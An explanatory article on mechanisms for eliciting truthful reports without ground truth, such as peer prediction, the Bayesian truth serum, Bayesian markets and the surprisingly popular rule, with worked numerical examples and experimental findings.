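*The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) describes a method for platforms on which each person rates only a few items. It pays people only when their answers match, and it pays more for rarer matches. The payment is inversely proportional to the square root of how often two people give that answer about the same item. In the example, a match on "positive" is worth 1/√0.4625 = 1.47 and a match on "negative" is worth 1/√0.1625 = 2.48. A buyer with a negative experience expects 0.46 × 2.48 = 1.15 from honesty and 0.54 × 1.47 = 0.79 from lying. The platform needs ratings of many items to estimate these frequencies, but the ratings can come from many different people.

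*Carrot and Stick* (2024) applies the bonus and penalty to comparisons between items, where each person compares only one pair. If people tend to prefer film A to film B, then A should also do better than B against a third film. Other people's comparisons of A and B with the third film can therefore determine the bonus and penalty for someone who compared A with B. Honesty is a strict equilibrium, and people earn more in it than in any other equilibrium where everyone uses the same strategy.

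### More than two answers

With more than two answers, matching can fail again because a different answer may be a better guess. Suppose that two students grade the same essays as good, fair or poor. The table shows how often each pair of honest grades occurs, followed in brackets by how often it would occur if the grades were unrelated:

| | Other says good | Other says fair | Other says poor |
|---|---|---|---|
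| Student says good | 20% (16%) | 16% (12%) | 4% (12%) |
| Student says fair | 16% (12%) | 10% (9%) | 4% (9%) |
| Student says poor | 4% (12%) | 4% (9%) | 22% (9%) |

If a student thinks an essay is fair, there is a 33% chance that the other student says "fair", compared with 30% for a different essay, so answering honestly earns her 0.03. But there is a 53% chance that the other student says "good", compared with 40% for a different essay, so she does better by lying and saying "good", which earns her 0.13.

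Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) worked out the conditions under which the original payments still make honesty optimal when there are more than two possible answers. They proposed *correlated agreement* for the other cases. The designer counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than by chance, even if they are different. In the example, "good" and "fair" count as agreeing with each other and with themselves, while "poor" agrees only with "poor". The designer then subtracts agreement across different essays, as before. The student who thinks an essay is fair now expects 0.87 − 0.70 = 0.17 from saying so and −0.17 from saying "poor".

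She would also get 0.17 from saying "good", because "good" and "fair" count as agreeing with the same answers. The more general rule therefore gives a weaker guarantee. Honesty earns at least as much as any other strategies the students might use together, and strictly more than any in which they ignore the essays, but a lie may earn just as much if it replaces one grade with another that the rule treats the same way. The designer also has to know which pairs of answers occur together unusually often, or estimate this from many reports. The rule still depends on the tasks being alike and on people treating them alike.

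### Paying for information

These payments all reward participants for reports that carry information about each other. Kong and Schoenebeck turned this observation into a general method. They pay participants according to the *mutual information* between their reports, a measure of how much one report reduces uncertainty about the other. If P(x, y) is the probability that one person reports x and the other reports y, the standard measure is

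I = Σ P(x, y) ln [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of reports. The fraction is 1 for every pair if the reports are unrelated, so I is then 0. Otherwise I is positive.

Honesty is optimal because of a theorem called the *data-processing inequality*. A participant who misreports applies some rule, possibly random, to what she observed. The theorem implies that no such rule can add information about the other person's report. For honest buyers in the product example, I is 0.0152. If one of them hides half of her negative experiences, she lies about only 17.5% of the products, but I falls to 0.0059. If she always says "positive", I falls to 0.

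The 0.0152 is also how much one buyer's honest report improves the average logarithmic score of a forecast of the other buyer's report. A forecast based only on the fact that 65% of reports are positive has an average score of −0.6474, and adding one honest report about the product raises that to −0.6322. Peer prediction pays buyers according to the second score without subtracting the first, so they gain by making their reports easier to predict.

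Other measures of the difference between actual and chance frequencies have the same property. One is the sum of the amounts by which pairs of answers occur more often than they would by chance. In the product example this sum is 0.08, the payment honest buyers received under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Correlated agreement pays the same sum when there are more than two possible answers.

A designer who doesn't know the probabilities has to estimate the mutual information from the reports, so the method again assumes that there are many similar tasks and that each person uses the same strategy on all of them. With few tasks, the estimate can be far off, and honesty is then only approximately optimal.

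In 2020, Kong found a measure that doesn't need a large sample. It uses the *determinant* of the table of report pairs, which for two answers is

D = P(both positive) × P(both negative) − P(positive, negative) × P(negative, positive).

For honest buyers, the determinant is 0.4625 × 0.1625 − 0.1875² = 0.04. If a buyer misreports, it is multiplied by the determinant of a table that describes her strategy. This multiplier always lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 if she is honest, −1 if she swaps the answers, 0 if she ignores her experience, and 0.5 if she hides half of her negative experiences.

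The designer can pay for this with a small sample by dividing the products that both buyers rated into two sets. He makes a table of counts for each set, computes each table's determinant and multiplies the two determinants. With two products in a set, the determinant is 1 if the buyers agree on both products and rate one positive and the other negative. It is −1 if they disagree on both products and each gives one positive and one negative rating, and 0 otherwise. For honest buyers, the determinant averages 0.08. The two sets are independent, so the average payment is 0.08² = 0.0064. A buyer who hides half of her negative experiences halves the average for each set, so she gets a quarter as much on average.

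Multiplying the two sets also means that a buyer doesn't need to guess whether the other is honest. If the other buyer always swaps his answers, both averages become negative, but their product is still 0.0064 for a buyer who tells the truth. Honesty is therefore optimal whatever strategy the other buyer uses. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because that proof required honesty to be best against every fixed set of reports, while Kong's guarantee concerns average payments when the other person applies one strategy to all tasks. If that strategy ignores what he observed, every report earns 0 on average and honesty has no advantage.

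Two people have to share at least twice as many tasks as there are possible answers, which means at least four tasks with two answers and ten with a five-star scale. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, note that this is often a fairly large number in practice. The payments are also very uncertain. To pay an honest buyer $1 on average for four products, the website would have to make each point worth about $156. She would win that amount 2.8% of the time, lose it 2.1% of the time and otherwise get nothing.

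### When the tasks are not alike

Assuming that the tasks are alike is reasonable for a batch of similar photographs but not for most surveys. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) gives the example of map services that ask users about places in a city. The usual answer differs from one place to the next.

Schoenebeck and Yu describe a reviewer who likes a paper on a topic that most people find dull. Suppose she thinks another reviewer will like it with probability 0.40, while 65% of all reviews are positive. Under the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, an honest positive review earns her 0.40 − 0.65 = −0.25, and a negative one earns her 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. This happens because the rule uses the average paper as its baseline, and she expects this paper to be less popular than average.

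Their own mechanism needs only one question and three people. In their example, Alice, Bob and Chloe have watched a political debate, and the organiser wants to know who they think won. Chloe is the *source* and Bob is the *target*, and both report their opinions. Alice is the *expert*. She forecasts Bob's report, sees Chloe's report and then forecasts Bob's again. Chloe's payment depends on how good the second forecast is, so she does best by giving Alice accurate information.

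Suppose Alice, Bob and Chloe have bought the same product. If Alice had a positive experience, she first forecasts that Bob will report "positive" with probability 0.71. She raises this to 0.76 if Chloe then reports "positive" and lowers it to 0.59 if Chloe reports "negative". If Chloe's experience was in fact negative, the chance that Bob's was positive is 0.59, so Alice's second forecast scores −0.68 on average if Chloe is honest and −0.75 if she lies. Honesty is also better for Chloe if Alice had a negative experience.

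The exact payments use logarithmic scores. Let L₁ be the score of Alice's first forecast and L₂ the score of her second. Then

- Alice, the expert, gets L₁ + L₂;
- Chloe, the source, gets L₂ − 3L₁;
- Bob, the target, gets nothing.

Alice wants both forecasts to be accurate. She makes her first forecast before seeing Chloe's report, so Chloe can't influence L₁ and wants L₂ to be as high as possible. The organiser chooses at random whether Bob or Chloe is the source, which gives Bob a reason to be honest too.

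The total payment is 2(L₂ − L₁), twice the improvement in the forecast. The rule subtracts L₁ three times from Chloe's payment to produce this total. If everyone always says "positive", Alice's first forecast is already perfect and the total is 0. For the three honest buyers, the total averages 0.024. Schoenebeck and Yu proved that honesty is a strict equilibrium and that it gives a higher total than any other equilibrium except relabelled versions of honesty. If the three buyers are alike and each takes every role in turn, each also earns more in the honest equilibrium than in any other in which they all behave alike.

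The organiser doesn't have to know any probabilities, because Alice makes the forecasts. Zhang had already left the calculation to participants in this way, but without a guarantee that honesty would earn the highest reward. Alice can also take context into account. If she knows that the paper's topic is unpopular, her first forecast of another reviewer's opinion will already be low. But Alice, Bob and Chloe must have a common prior, and Alice must be able to reason with it. She must also be able to learn something about Bob's observation from Chloe's that she could not learn from her own.

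In another version, the organiser pays Bob L₂ − L₁, so he gains if Chloe's report made his own look more likely. This works because the logarithmic score is symmetric. Chloe's report multiplies the probability of Bob's report by the same factor as his would multiply the probability of hers. Paying Bob the logarithm of that factor is therefore the same as paying him to help predict Chloe's report. The quadratic score lacks this symmetry, and Schoenebeck and Yu constructed a case in which Bob earns an average of 0.088 by being honest and 0.099 by lying.

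Alice doesn't need to see Chloe's report. The organiser can ask Alice to forecast Bob's report assuming Chloe said "positive", and pay her for the forecast only if Chloe did. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts the method to language models.

### Agreement on something irrelevant

All these mechanisms assume that participants' reports are connected only by the information the designer wants. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) object that people usually also share observations that are easier to make. For example, students who grade each other's essays can see an essay's length or number of spelling mistakes at a glance, and can use these to coordinate their grades without reading the essays.

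Suppose half the essays are long and length is unrelated to quality. If every student says "good" for a long essay and "poor" for a short one, their grades always match on the same essay and match half the time on different essays. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points per essay. If honest grades follow the same probabilities as the buyers' experiences, careful reading earns only 0.08 points per essay, before subtracting anything for the effort it takes.

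Gao and colleagues proved that no mechanism can rule this out if it uses only participants' reports and the designer doesn't know the probabilities. Suppose a mechanism can elicit two kinds of observation, and honest reports of the first pay at least as much as honest reports of the second. The first could be the superficial observation and the second the one the designer wants, and the designer couldn't tell this from the reports alone. If the superficial observation takes no effort and the other does, everyone is strictly better off reporting the superficial one.

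The mechanism of Schoenebeck and Yu doesn't reward the simplest version of this, grading by length. If Alice can see the essay's length too, she can predict the grade perfectly before she hears from Chloe, so Chloe's report doesn't improve the forecast and the total payment is 0. But the mechanism does reward some other versions. Suppose students grade by neatness, half the essays are neat, and each student independently judges neatness correctly 90% of the time. Chloe's report now helps Alice predict Bob's, and the total payment averages 0.126, about five times what honest judgements of quality earned in the example.

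As a remedy, Gao and colleagues favour having a trusted person grade some of the essays. For example, a teaching assistant could grade a random selection, and the teacher could pay students for agreeing with the assistant, again subtracting agreement across different essays. For all other essays, students get a fixed payment whatever grades they report. The assistant's grades can contain errors, as long as they are related to quality and not just to length. Since a student's payment no longer depends on what other students do, honest effort can be a dominant strategy.

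Using peer prediction for the essays that the assistant doesn't grade usually increases the number she has to grade, even though it adds another source of information. Suppose careful reading takes effort that a student values at 0.02 points, and that honest students earn 0.08 points on average for a checked essay while those who grade by length earn 0. If students earn a fixed number of points for unchecked essays, reading is worthwhile when the assistant checks at least 25% of the essays, because 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02.

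If the teacher uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for unchecked essays, honest students earn 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06 on each, while students who all grade by length earn 0.5. Honest students earn more overall only if the assistant checks at least 88% of the essays. To get one student to start reading while the others still grade by length, the assistant would have to check about 90%. Gao and colleagues proved that, under natural conditions, the fixed payment never needs more checks than peer prediction with any of the mechanisms from a dozen earlier papers. They also report that a grading system with fixed payments and spot checks worked well over three years in a large class.

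In 2015, Luca de Alfaro and colleagues proposed a different way to combine checks with peer prediction. The teacher arranges the students in layers, checks only the top one, and pays the students in each lower layer for agreeing with someone in the layer above. The students at the top are honest because the teacher checks them, so those in the next layer do best by being honest too, and the same reasoning applies to each layer below. If each student serves as the reference for ten others, the teacher can cover 1,110 students in three layers by checking only 10. Everyone has to know which layer they are in, because the argument starts from the top students knowing that the teacher will check them.

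Both remedies require someone who can judge at least a few of the answers independently. A teacher can grade some essays, but a researcher running a drug trial can't independently verify any subject's report of a headache.

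## How does the Bayesian truth serum work?

Peer prediction turns a buyer's report into a forecast, so the website's operator has to know how often good and bad products satisfy people. Drazen Prelec of MIT removed this requirement in 2004 in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*. His *Bayesian truth serum* (BTS) asks each person to answer a question and to forecast how everyone else will answer it. The organiser needs to know only which answers are possible.

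In *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (2019), Prelec gives examples of questions that suit the method, such as whether the respondent would vote for a referendum proposition or has had more than twenty sexual partners in the past year. Only she knows the answer, but it still affects what she should expect other people to say.

### The score

Let xₖ be the share of people who give answer k, and let ȳₖ be the geometric mean of everybody's forecasts of that share. (The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms.) A person who answers k and forecasts shares y₁, y₂ and so on gets

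ln(xₖ/ȳₖ) + α Σ xⱼ ln(yⱼ/xⱼ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers j, and α is a positive weight that the organiser chooses.

The first term is the *information score*. It is positive if the person's answer is more common than people forecast. The second term is the *prediction score*, a logarithmic scoring rule for her forecast. It is zero if the forecast is perfect and negative otherwise.

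An answer can earn a high information score without being popular. If everyone forecasts that 20% will say "no" and 30% do, then "no" scores ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41. "Yes" scores ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13, although more than twice as many people said it.

### Why one's own answer should seem surprisingly common

People who hold an opinion usually think it is more widespread than other people do. In Prelec's model this is a reasonable inference, because each person treats her own opinion as a sample of one from the population. Psychologists call it the false-consensus effect and often consider it a bias.

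We can see the effect in the product example, now with a very large number of buyers. A buyer with a positive experience forecasts that 71% of buyers will report "positive". She knows that some others had negative experiences and will forecast only 54%, so she expects the mean forecast to be about 66%, lower than her own. A buyer with a negative experience forecasts that 46% will report "negative" and expects the mean forecast to be about 36%. Both therefore expect their own answer to be more common than the group predicts on average, even though the second buyer thinks she is probably in the minority.

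If everyone is honest, the information scores are as follows:

| Product | Share who report "positive" | Mean forecast of that share | Score for "positive" | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 85% | 68% | 0.22 | −0.73 |
| Bad | 45% | 61% | −0.30 | 0.38 |

After a positive experience, a buyer thinks the product is good with probability 0.65. She expects 0.65 × 0.22 + 0.35 × (−0.30) = 0.04 from honesty and −0.34 from lying. After a negative experience, she thinks it is good with probability 0.21, so she expects 0.15 from honesty and −0.19 from lying.

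### Why honesty is an equilibrium

Suppose everyone else is honest. In a large population, one person cannot noticeably change the shares or the mean forecasts. Because the logarithmic score is proper, she does best by forecasting the shares she expects.

To show that her answer should be honest too, let P(s|k) be the probability that a person with experience k gives to state s, which in the example is whether the product is good or bad. Let P(j|k) be the share of people that she expects to have experience j. By Bayes' rule,

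xₖ = P(k)P(s|k)/P(s) and P(k|j) = P(k)P(j|k)/P(j).

If we substitute these into the information score, P(k) cancels and the score for answer k in state s becomes

ln P(s|k) − Σ xⱼ ln P(j|k) + c,

where c is the same for every answer.

A respondent who answers k therefore claims the beliefs of a person with experience k. She receives the logarithmic score for that person's belief about the product, minus the logarithmic score for that person's forecast of the reports. A lie lowers both scores on average, which reduces her payment through the first score but increases it through the second, because the second is subtracted.

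The saving can never exceed the loss, because other buyers' reports are only noisy evidence about the product. Two people's forecasts of a single report can therefore differ no more than their beliefs about the product do. This is a form of the data-processing inequality, which also underlies the payments based on mutual information. In the example, a buyer who says "negative" after a positive experience loses 0.45 on the first part and saves 0.06 on the second, for a net loss of about 0.38, which matches the difference between 0.04 and −0.34.

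If the organiser sets α to 1, an honest person's prediction score cancels the part that she gives up. Her total is then ln P(s|k) plus a constant that is the same for everyone. The people who gave the highest probability to the true state therefore earn the most, even though the organiser doesn't know which state is true. If the product is good, honest buyers with positive experiences total 0.17 and those with negative experiences total −0.95. The difference of 1.12 is ln(0.654/0.214), where 0.654 and 0.214 are the probabilities the two groups gave to the product being good.

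With this weight, the participants' scores add up to zero, so the organiser can pay the winners with what he collects from the losers.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

BTS requires the participants to have a common prior, though the organiser doesn't need to know it. The buyer from the earlier example had read so much praise that she was 90% sure the product was good. After a negative experience, she still thinks it is good with probability 0.71. If all the other buyers started from even odds, her expected score is −0.40 if she answers honestly and 0.07 if she lies.

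People must also draw the same conclusion from the same experience. Suppose one buyer knows she is hard to please and dislikes 80% of good products and 90% of bad ones. Her dislike is weak evidence that a product is bad, so she still thinks it is good with probability 0.47. She expects a score of −0.14 if she is honest and −0.06 if she lies, so she hides her dislike. Waggoner and Chen use restaurant ratings to make a similar point about peer prediction. Two people who both give four stars may expect quite different ratings from others if one of them is picky or especially fond of Chinese food.

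Different experiences must also lead to different forecasts of other people's answers. If people who find a product "good" and people who find it "very good" make the same forecasts, both answers earn the same score, and nobody has a reason to choose between them carefully.

The proof also needs many participants. Witkowski and Parkes (2014) showed in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* that BTS can reward lying in a group of three. In the version for small groups, the organiser compares a person with each of the others. For each comparison, he leaves out both people's reports and adjusts the remaining shares so that none is zero. With three buyers, only one report remains, and the adjustment gives its answer a share of two-thirds and the other answer one-third.

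In the product example, if the remaining buyer says "positive", the adjusted share of "positive" is 67%, below his own forecast of 71%. If he says "negative", the adjusted share of "positive" is 33%, below his forecast of 54%. Either way, only "negative" is surprisingly common. In each comparison, a buyer with a positive experience expects an information score of −0.18 from honesty and 0.21 from lying. With these probabilities, honesty becomes the better choice for her once there are at least seven buyers. The number needed depends on the prior, so an organiser who doesn't know the prior cannot work it out.

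Witkowski and Parkes also point out that a forecast of 0% or 100% can produce an infinitely negative score. If a respondent forecasts that nobody will say "negative" and someone does, her prediction score includes the logarithm of zero. Her forecast also makes the geometric mean of the forecasts for that answer zero, so the information score for "negative" becomes infinite.

Finally, participants must care only about their scores. Suppose a buyer had a bad experience, but the seller is a friend and she would give $5 to help him. She expects to score about 0.34 points more by being honest. If the website pays $10 a point, honesty is worth $3.36 to her, so she lies. At $15 a point, it is worth $5.04, so she tells the truth. A large enough payment can remove the temptation because she has only two answers to choose from, whereas a forecaster with an outside stake always gains by exaggerating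 a probability a little. But the organiser has to guess the size of the stake, which would be hard for the question about sexual partners.

### Other equilibria in the truth serum

Prelec proved that in an infinite population, honesty is the only strict equilibrium, apart from versions in which everyone relabels the answers in the same way. The theorem does not rule out equilibria that are not strict, in which a person can change her answer without gaining or losing, and some of these are uninformative.

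Suppose every buyer ignores her experience and says "positive" with probability 0.65, and everybody forecasts that 65% of buyers will say "positive". Both answers are then exactly as common as forecast, so both score zero. No buyer can gain by changing her answer, and the organiser learns nothing about the product.

If α is 1, the scores always add up to zero, so honest buyers earn no more as a group than these buyers do. With α = 0.5, honest buyers average about 0.04 each and the others still get zero. A lower α gives buyers a reason to prefer the honest equilibrium, but the organiser has to pay for it.

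### A version for three people

Witkowski and Parkes designed the *robust Bayesian truth serum* for groups of three or more. Participants answer the same two questions, but the mechanism uses one person's answer to adjust another person's forecast.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Chloe have bought the same product. If Alice reports "positive", the organiser raises Bob's forecast, and if she reports "negative", he lowers it by the same amount. He uses the largest adjustment that keeps both the raised and the lowered forecast between 0 and 1. He then treats the adjusted number as a forecast of Chloe's report and pays Alice its quadratic score, plus the quadratic score of her own forecast of Chloe's report.

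| Bob's experience | Bob's forecast | Raised | Lowered | Alice's belief after a positive experience | Alice's belief after a negative experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Negative | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

The last two columns show the probability Alice would give to a positive report from Chloe if she knew Bob's experience as well as her own. Bob based his forecast on his experience alone, so adding Alice's experience raises the probability above his forecast if hers was positive and lowers it below if hers was negative.

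Because the quadratic penalty grows with the size of the error, Alice wants the adjusted number to be as close as possible to her belief. The raised and lowered numbers are equally far from Bob's forecast, so the raised number is closer to her belief if her belief is above his forecast, and the lowered number is closer if it is below. Alice therefore does best by being honest, whatever Bob's experience was. After a positive experience, she expects 0.71 from honesty and 0.64 from lying, and after a negative one, 0.66 and 0.54. The logarithmic score would not work because it doesn't always favour the closer of two forecasts.

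Each person's total lies between 0 and 2, so nobody owes money. The organiser can also score people in groups of three as they arrive and publish their answers immediately, whereas with BTS he has to withhold the answers until the end.

This version still has equilibria other than the truthful one. Witkowski and Parkes suggest a way to stop them from paying more than truth-telling when there are at least four people. The organiser sets a fixed budget, leaves out one person at random, scores and pays the others, and gives the person left out whatever remains of the budget. The total payment is then the same in every equilibrium. Participants must not know in advance who will be left out.

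### More than two answers

Raising or lowering a forecast makes sense only when there are two possible answers. Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, replaced the adjustment with a payment for matching answers. If Alice and Bob give the same answer, Alice gets 1 divided by the share that Bob forecast for that answer. If their answers differ, she gets nothing for her answer. In both cases, she also gets a proper score for her own forecast.

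Suppose diners rate a restaurant's service as slow, normal or fast. Their forecasts of another diner's rating depend on their own experience:

| Own experience | Forecast for "slow" | Forecast for "normal" | Forecast for "fast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Normal | 16% | 60% | 24% |
| Fast | 20% | 40% | 40% |

A diner who had slow service thinks another diner is most likely to say "normal", with probability 0.4. But if the other diner says "normal", he will have forecast 60% for "normal", so a match pays only 1/0.6. Saying "normal" earns her 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 on average, and saying "fast" earns her 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The honest answer, "slow", earns her the most, 0.3/0.3 = 1.

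This works if the people who would give an answer assign it a higher probability than everyone else does. Radanovic and Faltings call this the *self-predicting* condition. It is weaker than requiring people to think their own answer is the most common one, and the diner with slow service does not think that.

The condition can fail, as in the example of students who grade essays as good, fair or poor. A student who thinks an essay is good sees a 50% chance that another student will say "good", but a student who thinks it is fair sees a 53.3% chance. The second student would earn 1 on average by answering honestly and 0.533/0.50 = 1.07 by saying "good".

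Radanovic and Faltings proved that some condition of this kind is necessary if there are at least three possible answers and the organiser pays separately for answers and forecasts. They also proved that the organiser cannot guarantee honesty without the forecast question, even under the self-predicting condition.

A year later, Radanovic and Faltings (2014), in *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals*, described a mechanism for small groups that doesn't need the self-predicting condition. Prelec explains that it penalises people who give the same answer but different forecasts. If people with the same experience make the same forecast, a liar's forecast won't match the forecasts of people who gave the same answer honestly. The impossibility proof doesn't apply because the payment for an answer depends on the forecast. The mechanism also works for answers on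 a continuous scale if people's beliefs are smooth enough.

### Bets instead of forecasts

Many people find it hard to forecast other people's answers in percentages. *Eliciting health beliefs* criticises BTS for requiring this forecast, because the extra question takes mental effort and makes the method harder to understand. In *Bayesian markets to elicit private information*, Baillon (2017) replaced the forecast with a trade. People answer a yes-or-no question and can then trade an asset whose value is the share of people who said "yes".

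Suppose the question is whether a customer had a positive experience, and the asset pays $1 times the share of "yes" answers. Customers with positive experiences expect the asset to be worth 71 cents, and those with negative experiences expect 54 cents. If the price is 60 cents, customers with positive experiences want to buy the asset and those with negative experiences want to sell it. The organiser lets only people who answered "yes" buy and only people who answered "no" sell.

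A buyer with a positive experience expects to gain 11 cents by saying "yes" and buying. If she says "no", she can only sell, and she would get 60 cents for something she thinks is worth 71, so the best she can do is not trade. A buyer with a negative experience expects to gain 6 cents by saying "no" and selling.

At a price of 80 cents, everyone would want to sell, so everyone would say "no". The organiser doesn't know which prices are suitable, but he can choose one at random and ask people whether they want to trade at it. He can then cancel all trades unless most people who said "yes" want to buy and most who said "no" want to sell.

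A market can also reward people for finding out the answer. Someone who hasn't tried the product thinks the asset is worth 65 cents, so she can gain 5 cents on average by saying "yes" and buying it for 60. If she tries the product and answers honestly, she gains 9.5 cents on average. *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2024) analyses a market of this type and finds an equilibrium in which people pay for information and then trade on it.

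### Choice-matching

Jakša Cvitanić, Prelec, Blake Riley and Benjamin Tereick introduced *choice-matching* in 2019. It allows more than two answers and works in finite groups. Each person answers the question and makes a forecast, which the organiser scores. Her payment combines her own score with the average score of others who gave the same answer.

Suppose the two parts have equal weight and the organiser uses the logarithmic score. As under peer prediction, a buyer with a positive experience expects a forecast of 71% to score −0.60 and a forecast of 54% to score −0.67. If she is honest, the others who gave her answer also forecast 71%, so she expects −0.60. If she lies, half of her payment depends on people who forecast 54%, so she expects −0.63. She therefore does best to choose the answer of the people whose forecasts she trusts most. This reasoning is easier to explain to participants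 than the logarithm of a share divided by a geometric mean.

### How much the participants must agree

Researchers disagree about whether three later mechanisms, the robust truth serum, Bayesian markets and choice-matching, still need a common prior. Prelec lists them as mechanisms that don't. *Simple bets to elicit private signals* (2021) includes all three among methods based on a common-prior assumption, and Witkowski and Parkes do assume one in their proof.

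The product example suggests that the mechanisms work when people's priors differ slightly but not when they differ a lot. Suppose one buyer thought the product was good with probability 0.6 before she tried it, while the others started at 0.5. After a negative experience, she values the market asset at 57 cents, so she still says "no" and sells it for 60. The buyer who was 90% sure values it at 73 cents after a negative experience, so she says "yes" and buys it. She would also lie under the robust truth serum and choice-matching, because her beliefs are closer to those of buyers with positive experiences.

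*Simple bets to elicit private signals* uses several items to weaken the assumption further. People only have to agree that two people's experiences of the same item are more closely related than their experiences of different items. They can disagree about how much more. Honesty is again an equilibrium, but not necessarily the only one.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Even when people answer honestly, the organiser has to decide what to conclude from their answers. BTS makes honesty an equilibrium, but as Waggoner and Chen note, the organiser never learns how the answers relate to the facts. This doesn't matter for a survey of voting intentions, because he only wants to know how many people gave each answer. But if he asks about a fact and people disagree, he needs a way to choose between their answers.

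In *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017), Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the *surprisingly popular* rule for combining people's answers. As in BTS, they ask each person for an answer and a forecast of how others will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people forecast. The rule doesn't pay anyone for honesty, so the participants could all receive the same fee.

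Prelec illustrates it with two questions about the capitals of US states:

| Question | Said "yes" | Average forecast of "yes" | Majority answer | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | 67% | 77% | Yes | No |
| Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? | 64% | 59% | Yes | Yes |

The surprisingly popular answer is right both times. Philadelphia is Pennsylvania's largest city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said "yes" mostly expected others to agree with them, while people who knew the right answer expected to be in the minority. "No" was therefore more common than the group had predicted. Giving more weight to confident people's answers would not have helped, because both sides were equally confident.

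To see why the rule works, suppose that 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital and that 67% say "yes" when it isn't. Someone who is unsure whether it is the capital will forecast a share between 67% and 90%, and someone who knows it isn't will forecast 67%. The average forecast is then above 67% unless everybody knows the truth, so fewer people say "yes" than the group forecasts. A simple vote can't distinguish the two cases because the majority says "yes" in both.

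The argument assumes that an answer is more common when it is true than when it is false, and that people know roughly how common it would be in each case. If people can only guess at what others believe, their forecasts may be wrong for reasons unrelated to the question.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on 490 questions on topics including state capitals, general knowledge, the diagnosis of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the questions for which people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than voting weighted by confidence.

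Baillon, Tereick and Wang (2025), in *Follow the money, not the majority*, use a Bayesian market for the same purpose. They trust the answer of whichever side makes a profit, the buyers or the sellers of the asset. In the product example, the asset costs 60 cents. If the product is good, 85% of people say "yes" and the buyers gain 25 cents. If it is bad, only 45% say "yes" and the sellers gain 15 cents. People also have a reason to be honest, because they trade for real money.

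BTS scores can also help an organiser decide which people to believe. Prelec describes an unpublished study by Olsson, Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and himself, in which 3,156 Americans took part in four surveys before and after an election. The fifth of respondents with the lowest scores gave the least reliable predictions of their own votes. Some of them may have answered without much thought, and giving their answers less weight can bring an estimate of the result closer to the truth. But Prelec warns that relying on the scores too heavily will overcorrect the estimate.

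## Do these mechanisms make people more truthful?

The proofs for peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum (BTS) assume that every participant can work out which answer will earn her the most. Under BTS, a survey respondent would have to estimate the information score of each answer. Prelec did not expect anyone to do this. According to Lehmann, he suggested in 2004 that researchers leave out the formula and just assure respondents that honest answers earn the most. Most experiments on BTS follow this advice, so they test how people respond to that assurance. In a smaller number of experiments, mostly on other mechanisms, researchers show participants how their answers determine their pay.

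### Promising that honesty pays

An experimenter can count false answers only if she knows the true ones. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked 133 people whether they recognised 72 names and terms from fields such as philosophy, computing and the life sciences. They had invented a third of these items without telling the participants, so any claim to recognise one of those was false.

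Some participants read that a scoring method by an MIT professor rewards honest answers, and that the third of them with the highest scores would get $25. The others read a request to answer honestly and learned that a random third of them would get $25. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they said they recognised, which gave them a reason to lie. They claimed to recognise the following shares of the items:

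| | No promise | No promise, 10 cents per item | BTS promise | BTS promise, 10 cents per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real items | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| Invented items | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |

Paying people 10 cents for each item they claimed to know doubled false claims among those who had not been promised a chance at a $25 bonus, but made no difference among those who had. Weaver and Prelec deliberately set the payments so that honesty would earn more on average. Someone who claimed to know every item would have collected about $4 more in 10-cent payments than an honest participant, while a one-in-three chance of $25 is worth $8.33.

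In another experiment, 70 people earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. Those who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for those who received BTS payments. Everyone had either the oath or BTS, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the oath had any effect.

The promise also reduced exaggeration about generosity. People often say they would give money to a good cause but refuse when the money is real. Weaver and Prelec held votes on whether each participant should donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, with the majority deciding for everyone. Barrage and Lee (2010), in *A penny for your thoughts*, held similar votes among students. The table shows the share who voted to donate, using Lehmann's averages over two votes for Barrage and Lee:

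| Vote | Weaver and Prelec | Barrage and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Real money | 44% | 40% |
| Hypothetical | 76% | 81% |
| Hypothetical, with BTS promise | 47% | 66% |

The exaggeration almost disappeared in one study, but more than half of it remained in the other. Barrage and Lee found that the promise did no better than warning people that hypothetical votes tend to be too generous, and that it worked only on women and on people with little experience of experiments. Weaver and Prelec suspect the two studies' results differed because their instructions did. Chance may also have contributed, since Weaver and Prelec had only 114 voters in four groups. With about 28 people in a group, a figure like 47% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

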